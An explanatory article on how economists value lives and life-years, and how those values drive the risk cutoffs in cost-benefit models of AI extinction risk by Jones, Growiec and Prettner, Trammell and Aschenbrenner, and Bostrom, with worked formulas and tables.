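# Valuing lives and life-years saved by AI in cost-benefit models of AI risk

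## How economists put a value on lives and life-years

Economists and philosophers use cost-benefit models of AI risk to try to work out whether, and how fast, to build advanced artificial intelligence. The models compare the possible gains, chiefly faster economic growth and longer, healthier lives, with the chance of human extinction. Many of them produce a risk cutoff, the highest probability of AI-caused extinction at which going ahead is still worthwhile under the model's assumptions. Longer lives are often the largest gain, so the cutoff depends heavily on the value assigned to a year of life.

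A model can weigh the chance that AI lengthens lives against the chance that it kills everyone by counting only years of life. But if the model also includes higher incomes, it needs a common unit for years and dollars, so modellers borrow from the economics of health and safety. Governments have long had to compare money with small risks of death in health and safety policy, using a framework that *Mortality risk, insurance, and the value of life* (Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif, 2018) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1968 work.

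### The value of a statistical life

The central quantity is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in their risk of death, expressed per death avoided. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. If nobody pays, one of them will die, on average. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that one expected death, so their VSL is $10 million. Dividing one person's $1,000 by the 1-in-10,000 risk gives the same answer.

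Each person in this example has decided only what a small risk to themselves is worth. No one can tell which of the 10,000 would have died, so no one has put a price on a known person's life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) page of answers to common questions, explains that the VSL does not estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. Someone facing certain death might give up everything they own, and the amount would mostly reflect their wealth. The EPA found the term misleading enough to propose "value of mortality risk reduction" instead, with figures quoted per one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million then becomes $10 per one-in-a-million chance, which is the same value in different units. The VSL is a price for small changes in risk, and whether it holds for extinction or for centuries of extra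 life is a separate question.

Economists measure the value of a statistical life (VSL) mainly in two ways. The first is to compare wages. If two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more, workers who are indifferent between them have an implied VSL of $10 million. In practice, dangerous jobs also tend to differ from safe ones in skill and unpleasantness, so economists have to use statistical methods to separate the pay for danger from the pay for everything else. Purchases of smoke detectors or safer cars allow similar inferences. The second way is to ask people, in carefully designed surveys, what they would pay for a given reduction in risk. Surveys can include retired and sick people, whom wage data miss, but respondents don't actually have to pay the amounts they state.

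There is a large body of evidence, including 277 studies from 49 countries that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, compared in a 2025 review (cited in Hubbell and Krupnick 2026, *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*). But most estimates concern risks that last a year or a few years, and the average participant is around 40 (Hammitt 2023, *Consistent Valuation of a Reduction in Mortality Risk using Values per Life*).

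### What US agencies use now

The Department of Health and Human Services puts the VSL at $14.1 million for risks in 2026, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). All three come from a literature review with values in 2013 dollars, which the department raises each year for inflation and growth in earnings. The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version effective from March 2026, gives $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the analysis and apply to everyone regardless of age or income. The worked examples here use $10 million, a round number somewhat below current practice.

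Agencies changed how they use these figures in 2025 and 2026. The most prominent change came in January 2026, when EPA (2026) announced in its economic analysis of a gas turbine rule that it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that its past estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, and said it would report only emissions until it had enough confidence in the modelling. Hubbell and Krupnick, economists at the research institute Resources for the Future, reply that EPA had published uncertainty ranges alongside its estimates for decades. They add that the same analysis has only a few lines on the uncertainty in industry's costs.

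This is weak evidence against the VSL itself. EPA lists mortality valuation among its uncertainties, but most of its argument concerns air chemistry and epidemiology, and it still recommends the $7.4 million figure on its guidance page, which it updated the same month. The standard of confidence that EPA now demands would also rule out every AI-risk model, since their inputs are far less certain than any in air pollution research.

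In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. It withdrew that guidance on 24 February 2026 and went back to one value of a statistical life (VSL) for all ages, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

### From a life to a year of life

A medical advance delays death, so valuing it requires a price for each year of life it adds. The common method divides a VSL by the number of years that a typical participant in the studies has left. At age 40 that is roughly 40 years, so a VSL of $10 million gives $10 million ÷ 40 = $250,000 per year.

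The other version of the calculation brings in discounting, the practice of reducing the weight of later benefits at a fixed yearly rate. At 3%, a benefit one year away counts for 97% of its full value and a benefit 40 years away for 31%. Adding up the weights for 40 years gives

(1 − 1.03⁻⁴⁰) ÷ 0.03 ≈ 23.1,

so 40 years of life count as 23.1 years. The life-year is then worth $10 million ÷ 23.1, or about $430,000.

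Discounting raises the value of a current life-year because the total value of the life is held at $10 million. Distant years contribute less to that total, so near ones must contribute more. A year lived now is worth $430,000, while a year lived three decades from now is worth only about $180,000 today. A modeller who uses the $430,000 figure therefore has to discount the added years at the same rate. Multiplying it by 40 undiscounted years would value the life at $17 million instead of $10 million.

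The choice of rate matters a great deal, as the same illustrative $10 million shows when spread over 40 years at other rates:

| Discount rate | 40 years count as | Value of a life-year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.0 years | $250,000 |
| 2% | 27.4 years | $366,000 |
| 3% | 23.1 years | $433,000 |
| 7% | 13.3 years | $750,000 |
| 10% | 9.8 years | $1,023,000 |

The value doubles between the 2% row and the 7% row, without any new evidence about what people will pay for safety. In November 2023 the White House budget office lowered the discount rate for federal cost-benefit analyses to 2%, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. By autumn 2025 EPA was telling users of COBRA, one of its air-pollution tools, to go back to 3% and 7%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate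 Policy*. The health department also uses 3% and 7%. Kearsley divides the $14.1 million VSL by discounted life expectancy at age 40 to get $611,000 per life-year at 3% and $1.03 million at 7%.

All of these figures come from dividing a VSL, but the economist W. Kip Viscusi has also tried to estimate the life-year value directly from labour-market data. The abstract of his forthcoming article, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026), gives a value of $600,000 to $800,000 at a 3% discount rate, based on death rates by industry and occupation. His direct estimates were higher than those he derived from the VSL, so simple division may understate what workers will give up for a year of life. Models of AI risk often express the life-year value as a multiple of annual consumption per person. The economist Charles Jones sets this multiple at 6 for the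 United States.

### Mortality hazard and life expectancy

A model that estimates how many years AI might add to people's lives has to describe when people die, usually with the mortality hazard, m, which is the yearly probability of dying. If m is constant, the chance of surviving another t years is e⁻ᵐᵗ, and adding up those chances over all future years gives a remaining life expectancy of 1/m. A hazard of 2.5% a year therefore means 40 more years on average. Cutting the hazard to 1% raises that to 100 years, and cutting it to 0.5% raises it to 200.

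The risk of death rises steeply with age, and assuming a constant hazard is a simplification. Agencies use life tables, which give the hazard at every age. Using a life table barely changes the results of the worked example. With the table for American women, Hammitt gets $235,000 per life-year from a $10 million VSL without discounting and $433,000 with a 3% discount rate.

### Quality-adjusted life-years

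Some of the years that medicine adds are spent in illness. Health economists account for this with the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which is a year of life multiplied by a weight for health, where 1 is full health and 0 is as bad as death. Ten years at a weight of 0.8 make 8 QALYs. In Kearsley's figures, an average American aged 40 can expect 40.7 more years, which amount to 33.6 QALYs, an average weight of about 0.83. Because the same VSL is divided among fewer QALYs than life-years, each QALY is worth more. At a 3% discount rate, a QALY is worth $726,000 and a life-year $611,000.

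### When the three measures disagree

For a 40-year-old facing a one-year risk, the VSL, the life-year value and the value per QALY all give the same result, because analysts derive the life-year and QALY values from the VSL at that age. At other ages the results differ. Hammitt considers a reduction of 5 in 100,000 in the risk of dying within one year. With a constant VSL of $10 million, the reduction is worth $500 at any age. With a constant, undiscounted life-year value, it is worth $500 at age 40, about $955 for a newborn with some 81 years ahead, and about $115 for an 80-year-old with fewer than ten. Discounting at 3% narrows the gap, to roughly $645 for the newborn and $170 for the 80-year-old. Using QALYs widens it slightly, because health declines with age.

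The disagreement can grow when the reduction in risk lasts for life, as it would with most of the medical progress that AI might bring. If a treatment lowers the annual risk of death by the same small amount at every age, the undiscounted life-year measure values starting it at birth 3.5 times as much as starting it at 40, and starting it at 80 only 6% as much as at 40. A treatment that removes a fixed fraction of the risk probably better represents progress against heart disease and cancer, since most of its benefit comes in old age. By the same measure, starting this treatment at birth is worth only 9% more than starting it at 40. With a 3% discount rate, the order reverses, and the treatment is worth 0.38 times as much to a newborn as to a 40-year-old, and 1.24 times as much to an 80-year-old as to a 40-year-old. This is because the newborn has to wait most of a lifetime for the added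 years, so discounting reduces their value more.

At most one of the three values can be the same at every age, and it is unsettled which comes closest. Many studies find that the VSL rises and then falls over life, but they disagree about when it peaks and how much it changes. In models of AI risk, the choice of which value to hold constant affects both costs and benefits. In an extinction, a child would lose about seventy years of life and an 80-year-old fewer than ten. These losses are equal under a constant VSL, but the child's is several times larger under a constant life-year value.

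Bauer and colleagues point out that, in the standard framework for valuing life-years, one extra month for each of 120 healthy people is worth exactly as much as ten extra years for one 50-year-old with an inoperable brain tumour, because both add up to 120 months. In surveys, people do not see the two as equal. Bauer and colleagues attribute the mismatch to an old simplifying assumption that everyone holds all their wealth in annuities, which pay a fixed income for life. A patient with money in the bank can spend it faster after learning that time is short, so they consume more in each remaining year, which makes each year worth more. If they are right, a year gained by curing the gravely ill is worth more than a year gained by keeping healthy people healthy, and a model that gives every added year the same value will misjudge one or the other.

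### Diminishing returns to consumption

An extra $1,000 does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists use a number called curvature, γ, to describe how fast the benefit shrinks as consumption rises. In the formula most of them use, the benefit of one more dollar is proportional to c⁻ᵞ, where c is consumption. With γ = 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the benefit of the next dollar. With γ = 2, doubling it cuts the benefit to a quarter, and a tenfold rise cuts it to a hundredth.

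Curvature is built into the VSL as well. For a person with one period left to live, Hammitt's model gives

VSL = u(c) ÷ (p × u′(c)),

where u(c) is the benefit of being alive with consumption c, u′(c) is the benefit of one more dollar, and p is the chance of surviving the period. As people grow richer u′(c) falls, and they will give up more dollars for the same safety. How many more is a question for the data. The direction alone explains why a model in which AI makes everyone rich tends to find extra years worth more than extra money.

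Models that count QALYs and ignore income can mislead when incomes rise sharply. Bleichrodt and Quiggin (1999), in *Life-cycle preferences over consumption and health*, proved that counting QALYs agrees with a full cost-benefit analysis only under strict conditions. Lifetime wellbeing must be the sum of wellbeing in each period, health must multiply the benefit of consumption, and consumption must stay constant through life. An AI boom that multiplied incomes would violate the last condition. If the other two still held, a healthy year after the boom should count for more than a healthy year before it.

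## How the value of a life-year enters growth-and-risk models

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. He published the final version, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), in *American Economic Review: Insights*. His model weighs consumption against survival, using the value of a year of life as the exchange rate between them.

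### From a price to a utility function

Jones starts from a formula for the benefit a person gets from one year of life with consumption c:

u(c) = ū + c¹⁻ᵞ ÷ (1 − γ)

Here γ is curvature and ū is a constant. Jones counts being dead as zero. When γ is above 1, the second term is negative (with γ = 2 it is −1/c), so without a positive ū everyone in the model would be better off dead. In this case ū is also the upper limit on the benefit of a year, because the second term approaches zero as consumption grows. With γ = 1 the formula becomes ū + log c, which has no upper limit.

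Nobody can observe ū directly, so Jones works it out from the price of life. He defines the life-year ratio as

v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c).

Dividing the benefit of a year of life by u′(c), the benefit of one more dollar, gives the year's value in dollars. Dividing that by c, annual consumption per person, gives its value in years of consumption. For the United States, Jones divides an undiscounted $250,000 per life-year by consumption of about $40,000 per person, which gives 6.25, and rounds to 6.

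If today's consumption is set to 1, then u′(c) is also 1 and the value of a year of life today is 6. With γ = 2, ū − 1 = 6, so ū = 7. With γ = 3, ū − ½ = 6, so ū = 6.5.

Most of the paper's results follow from this step. With γ = 2, a year of ordinary American life today is worth 6, and a year of life with infinite wealth is worth 7. AI can therefore raise the value of each year of life by at most a sixth, however rich it makes people.

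### How long to run a dangerous machine

Jones first considers a simple case in which an AI raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs but also has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The question is how long people should leave it on.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction g, so 10% growth is worth 0.1 years of consumption. It also brings a probability δ of losing lives, whose value v(c) is also measured in years of consumption. Continuing is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, and it makes sense to stop when v(c) reaches g/δ, which is 10 if δ is 1%. As people get richer, v(c) rises, and at some point another year of growth is no longer worth the risk.

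With γ = 1, the life-year ratio rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so living standards must rise 55-fold to take it from 6 to 10. The AI therefore runs for 40 years, with a total extinction risk of 33%. With γ = 2, the ratio is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57%, so the AI runs for four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%.

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is 5. The value of American life is already 6, which is higher, so people should never switch the machine on, whatever the curvature. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works. The case also favors AI in one respect, because consumption stops growing once the machine is off. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a summary and extension for non-economists, assumes that ordinary growth of 2% continues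 without AI. This shortens the best running time, in one case from 37 years to 15.

### The risk cutoff

Jones's second model also allows AI to lengthen lives. Society decides once whether to adopt AI. If it does, everyone dies immediately with probability δ. Otherwise, growth rises from g₀ to gAI and the mortality hazard falls from m₀ to mAI. Welfare, U, is the sum of the benefits to everyone alive in each future year, with later years counting for less.

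Extinction is worth zero, so adopting AI is worth (1 − δ) × U(gAI, mAI), and refusing it is worth U(g₀, m₀). The cutoff is the value of δ that makes the two equal:

δ* = 1 − U(g₀, m₀) ÷ U(gAI, mAI)

With γ = 2 anyone can work this out by hand. Welfare per person alive today comes to

U = 7 ÷ r − 1 ÷ (r + g),

where r is the discount rate, minus the birth rate, plus the mortality hazard. The first term is what welfare would be if everyone had infinite consumption from today. The second is the shortfall because they do not, and faster growth makes it smaller. Jones sets the discount rate minus the birth rate at 1% and the mortality hazard at 1%, so r is 2%. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year.

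- Without AI: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.04 = 350 − 25 = 325.
- With AI and 10% growth: 7 ÷ 0.02 − 1 ÷ 0.12 = 350 − 8.3 = 341.7.
- With AI, 10% growth and half the mortality: 7 ÷ 0.015 − 1 ÷ 0.115 = 466.7 − 8.7 = 458.0.

Faster growth alone gives a cutoff of 1 − 325 ÷ 341.7, or 4.9%. Adding the fall in mortality raises it to 1 − 325 ÷ 458.0, or 29.0%.

Jones repeats the exercise for other degrees of curvature, and for a "singularity" in which AI delivers infinite consumption at once. His cutoffs are:

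| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Singularity, same mortality | Singularity, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 (the top row) or lower, a singularity is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and gives it as a reason to prefer higher curvature. In the other two rows, higher consumption hardly changes the acceptable extinction risk. When γ = 2, moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises that risk by about two percentage points, while halving mortality raises it by 24.

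To separate the two effects further, suppose AI halves mortality but leaves growth at 2%. Welfare is then 7 ÷ 0.015 − 1 ÷ 0.035 = 438.1, and the cutoff is 25.8% (own calculation). Longer life therefore accounts for nearly 26 of the 29 percentage points of risk that Jones's planner would accept.

Some of this depends on how the model treats mortality and population. With a constant hazard, halving mortality doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, which Jones calls a large change. He also holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality permanently raises population growth, and part of the gain consists of extra people. He offers a second example to show that the result does not depend on permanent population growth. If the same number of people are born each year, their consumption never changes and nobody discounts the future, then doubling the length of life doubles total welfare, and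 a planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. But doubling the length of life in this example also doubles the number of people alive at any time, and the planner counts each of them.

Jones's treatment of extinction is more questionable. For his planner, a 10% chance that everybody dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same danger either way. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that this could lower the cutoffs. He also leaves out the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk. His results are sensitive to the discount rate, and with a low enough rate the cutoffs for halved mortality exceed 90%.

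### How much the price of life matters

The figure of 6 is uncertain. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones uses 2023 data to put American consumption at $56,000 per person a year, which makes a $250,000 life-year worth about 4.5 years of consumption. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses 4 in its simulation and cites an estimate of roughly 5 for the United States in 2019.

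Other adjustments push the ratio up. Jones divides $10 million by 40 undiscounted years, although his model discounts the future. At a 2% discount rate the same $10 million makes $366,000 per life-year, and the ratio is back to 6.5 even with the higher consumption figure. The health department's $611,000, which assumes 3%, gives nearly 11. (That sets a 2026 price against 2023 consumption, so it is a little too high.)

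Running these ratios through Jones's formula with γ = 2 gives the following cutoffs (own calculation, apart from Jones's row):

| Source of the ratio | v | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation | 4 | 6.9% | 30.7% |
| $250,000 ÷ $56,000 | 4.5 | 6.3% | 30.2% |
| Jones, $250,000 ÷ $40,000 | 6 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| $611,000 ÷ $56,000 | 10.9 | 2.8% | 27.4% |

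From the top row to the bottom, the value of life nearly triples and the cutoff for growth alone falls by more than half, but the cutoff with longer lives barely changes.

The reason is that a gamble on growth stakes lives to win money, so everything depends on how much money a life is worth. With γ = 2, extra consumption can never add more than 1 to the value of a year, and what people stand to lose is v. If v doubles, the prize stays the same and the stake doubles. A gamble on longer life has years on both sides. Suppose consumption never changed. Welfare would be v ÷ r with AI and without it, and the cutoff would be

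1 − (v ÷ 0.02) ÷ (v ÷ 0.015) = 1 − 0.015 ÷ 0.02 = 25%,

whatever v was. Jones's way of putting this is that mortality reductions are "in the same units" as extinction risk. All the effort that economists have put into measuring the VSL therefore has little bearing on the larger cutoffs in his table. Those depend on how many years AI adds, and on how the model weighs years that come late.

The value of a life-year does matter in his simpler case of a machine that people can switch off. With a yearly extinction risk of 2%, he advises never starting the machine because a life-year is worth 6 times annual consumption, which is above the threshold of 5. If the ratio were 4.5, people should run the machine for five years with γ = 1, at a total risk of about 10%, or for a little under one year with γ = 2, at a risk of just under 2% (own calculation). People in poorer countries would have reason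 to run it for longer still, since the ratio is lower at lower incomes.

With γ = 2, doubling consumption would raise the dollar value of a life-year more than fourfold. This is a strong assumption about how the value of life changes with income, which economists can check against data.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far lower cutoffs than Jones, and the value placed on life seems to explain most of the difference. Like Jones, they compare a world of fast growth and possible extinction with an ordinary one, but they leave out gains in life expectancy. With curvature of 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth under AI, their planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of only 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their table gives a probability of 0.0028.) If extinction were certain but delayed, the planner would want it to come at least 196 years after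 an AI takeover.

Growiec and Prettner set the benefit of life to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, rather than using a VSL, and measure everything in multiples of that level. Working backwards from their table suggests that they put today's consumption at about 47,000 times subsistence, which would mean people could survive on about a dollar a year. At their preferred curvature, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, roughly 70 times Jones's figure. Changing only v, to 6, would put the cutoff at about 16% (own calculation). Their conclusion that a planner should tolerate almost no risk therefore depends on a value of life that no wage or survey study would support.

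### What to spend on safety

In the 2023 paper, people could refuse AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. The monetary value of life is central again because people are trading money directly for survival.

Jones again values a life at $10 million, or about 180 years of consumption at $56,000 a year. At that value, a person would give up $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP while limiting a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk.

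In the model, people spend part of their income on safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption. Jones writes this condition as

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

The share of income spent on safety is s. On the right, η is the percentage by which extinction risk falls when that spending rises by 1%, δ is the extinction risk, and V is the value of remaining life in years of consumption. If η is 0.01, δ is 1% and V is 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, and people should spend a little under 2% of their income on safety.

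In the full model, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This result depends heavily on the value placed on a life. Optimal spending is 8.3% of GDP at $5 million per life and 20.2% at $15 million. If people also care about one future generation as large as their own, optimal spending is 29.5%.

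Since nobody knows the right parameter values, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of runs it was at least 1% (more than $310 billion a year for the United States), and in 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

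The 15.8% looks too high even if one accepts every assumption behind it. Giving up 15.8% of $56,000 a year for ten years costs a person about $88,000. In return, the risk of extinction falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The mismatch seems to arise because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption, while the model's period is ten years, so the model counts only one year of what people pay for safety. If it counted all ten, the first dollar of spending would return about 42 cents in benefits, and the best amount to spend in the baseline case would be zero (own calculation). The average of 8.1% comes from the same equation, so it is probably too high too.

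Jones's more basic point still holds. People who would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk would pay $10,000 a year for ten years, if the money removed it. The difficulty is the assumption about how much risk money can remove. With the cost spread over ten years, spending becomes worthwhile if a year's GDP can remove more than about 80% of the avoidable risk instead of 50%, or if people count the future generation, as in Jones's variant. A small, well-aimed research programme might remove much more risk per dollar than either figure implies, but Jones's formula does not allow for cheap early successes of that kind.

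The 2025 paper counts AI's danger to life and almost none of its benefit to life. Longer lives appear only as a reason why a life might be worth $15 million instead of $10 million, and in a remark that future people may live longer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the hope of living to 200 is a reason to accept more risk, because refusing AI means giving up the extra years. But if AI is coming anyway, extinction would destroy those years too, so they are a reason to spend more on preventing it. The two results are consistent, but quoting only one gives a misleading idea of what longer lives imply.

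### If standing still is dangerous too

In Jones's cutoff model, a society that turns AI down faces no further risk of extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revised version of their paper, object to a growing literature that studies the trade-off in such static settings, where stagnation is perfectly safe. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases already exist. If they carry even a small risk of extinction each year, a society that stops developing will face that risk forever and will eventually go extinct.

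They think further development could lower the danger in two ways. It could bring technical solutions sooner, such as better vaccines. It would also make people richer, and richer people will give up more consumption for safety, for the same reason that v rises with income in Jones's model. Risk might therefore rise for a while and then fall, as pollution has in some countries.

How far this applies to AI depends on where the danger comes from. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner separate "state risk", which comes from living with a given level of technology, from "transition risk", which comes from developing something new. Getting through a dangerous period faster reduces state risk but not necessarily transition risk, and they place Jones's AI model in the transition-risk group. The 2025 text makes the same distinction in a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business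 newsletter. If dangerous experiments will happen anyway, doing them sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and crowding them together can increase it.

A small change to Jones's model shows how much the objection matters there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation puts today's extinction risk at about 0.1% a year. Suppose this risk continues forever without AI. It acts like extra mortality, raising r from 2% to 2.1% and lowering welfare without AI from 325 to 309. If a successful AI would remove the risk, the cutoff rises from 4.9% to 9.6% for faster growth alone, and from 29.0% to 32.5% with halved mortality. If AI would leave the risk unchanged, the cutoffs are 5.0% and 28.0% (own calculation).

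The cutoff rises only if AI would make the world safer afterwards, so showing that the world is already dangerous isn't enough. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give reasons to hope for that but don't show that AI in particular would do it. The gain from speed also seems modest. In their simulation, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving in the long run, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises it by 0.7 percentage points. The jump would lower the chance of survival if it carried a one-off extinction risk of more than about 1.1%.

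## Models that compare life-years with life-years

In Jones's cutoff model, the price of life made little difference once AI lengthened lives, because both the possible gains and the possible losses included years of life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves money out. He asks when people should launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) if the aim is to give those alive today as many years of good life as possible.

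Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who exist now, so the loss of future generations has no weight in his calculation. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds or whether we live in a simulation. About 170,000 people die every day, and most people alive today have only a few decades left. Some critics of AI development liken it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky heart surgery, because a patient who refuses the operation dies of the disease, while someone who refuses to play Russian roulette stays healthy.

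### The launch rule

The simplest version of the model offers two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, people face a constant mortality hazard m₀, so they can expect 1/m₀ more years. If each year has a quality weight q₀, those years are worth q₀ ÷ m₀. A launch kills everyone at once with probability x. Otherwise it lowers the hazard to m₁ and changes the quality weight to q₁. Launching is the better option if

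(1 − x) × q₁ ÷ m₁ > q₀ ÷ m₀,

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

The right-hand side is the risk cutoff. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). He assumes they would have 1,400 years after a successful launch, the life expectancy of people who always kept a healthy 20-year-old's risk of death. If quality of life is the same with and without superintelligence, the cutoff is 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97.1%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33.3%.

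The cutoff depends only on the ratio of the two life expectancies. Doubling life expectancy gives a cutoff of 50%, the same as Jones found without discounting the future. The assumption of 1,400 years matters less than it may seem, since 400 years would give a cutoff of 90%.

At a 97% risk, launching raises each person's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 42, but with a 97% chance of dying immediately and a 3% chance of living for 1,400 years. Many people would refuse that bet even if nobody else's life depended on it, so a high cutoff for life expectancy is not by itself a reason to launch.

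### Why the price of life cancels

Putting a price on each year would not change Bostrom's cutoff, provided that every year has the same price, whether it is someone's 41st or their 900th. At $250,000 a year, never launching is worth $10 million per person and a successful launch is worth $350 million, so the cutoff is still 1 − 10 ÷ 350, or 97.1%. Any other price would change both amounts by the same factor.

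Once consumption is included, the value placed on a year of life affects the result again. In Jones's formula with γ = 2, a year of American life is worth 6 years of today's consumption, and would be worth at most 7 with unlimited wealth. Using 7 ÷ 6 as the quality ratio q₁ ÷ q₀ raises Bostrom's cutoff from 97.1% to 97.6% in the 1,400-year case, and from 33.3% to 42.9% in the 60-year case (own calculation). Leaving out consumption therefore matters little if AI brings very long lives, but much more if it brings twenty extra years. If a year of life were worth 4.5 years of consumption instead of 6, the cutoff in the 60-year case would be 45.5%.

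The method also cannot account for the monetary cost of safety. A government choosing between a year's delay and a large research programme would again need a value of a statistical life (VSL) to compare lives with dollars.

### When to launch

Few people propose never building superintelligence, so Bostrom's second model calculates how long to wait before launching it. During the wait, people die at the pre-launch rate of 2.5% a year and miss the long lives that a successful launch would bring. Meanwhile, safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by a fixed fraction each year. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is 45% after one year and 40.5% after two.

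Let S(t) be a person's chance of surviving until a launch at time t, and P(t) the risk of catastrophe at that time. The person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − S(t)) ÷ m₀ + S(t) × (1 − P(t)) ÷ m₁.

The first term is the years they can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance that they live to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years.

Bostrom solves for the date that makes E(t) as large as possible. Rearranging his solution gives a simpler rule, which is to launch as soon as the risk has fallen to

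(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r),

where r is the speed of safety progress as a continuous rate (about 0.105 for 10% a year). With no progress, r is zero and the rule gives the same 97.1% as before.

The table gives Bostrom's optimal delays for five starting levels of risk. The second column is the risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile (own calculation).

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
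|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | now | now | now | now | now |
| 0.1% | 93.4% | now | now | now | now | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69.3% | now | now | now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
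| 99% | 0.5% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

One entry differs from Bostrom's. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but his formula gives 31.4 years, as a reader noted in the comments on the LessWrong forum's version.

Both very slow and very fast progress in safety favour an early launch. If the starting risk is 50% and safety work lowers it by 1% a year, waiting a year reduces the risk to 49.5%, a gain of half a percentage point. But 2.5% of people die in that year, and half of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the wait loses about 1.25 points, more than it gains. If the risk instead falls by 90% a year, the first year of waiting cuts it from 50% to 5%, which far outweighs the deaths, but after two years it is down to 0.5% and there is almost nothing left to gain. The optimal delay is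 longest at rates in between. From a starting risk of 50%, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year (own calculation).

A launch can still be very dangerous after a short optimal delay. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the optimal delay is 9.4 years. By then about 21% of the people alive today have died, and the launch still has an 18.6% chance of killing everyone else. The delay is optimal because it raises life expectancy to about 910 years, from 700 with an immediate launch (own calculation). Waiting longer would make the launch safer, but too many of the people Bostrom counts would die first.

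The advice to wait doesn't repeat every year, because the risk will be lower next year while the risk level at which to launch stays the same. A reader had wondered whether it would repeat, since the people alive next year will also have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom does think that real decision-makers might keep postponing, through impatience or because those in charge are always healthy enough to prefer waiting.

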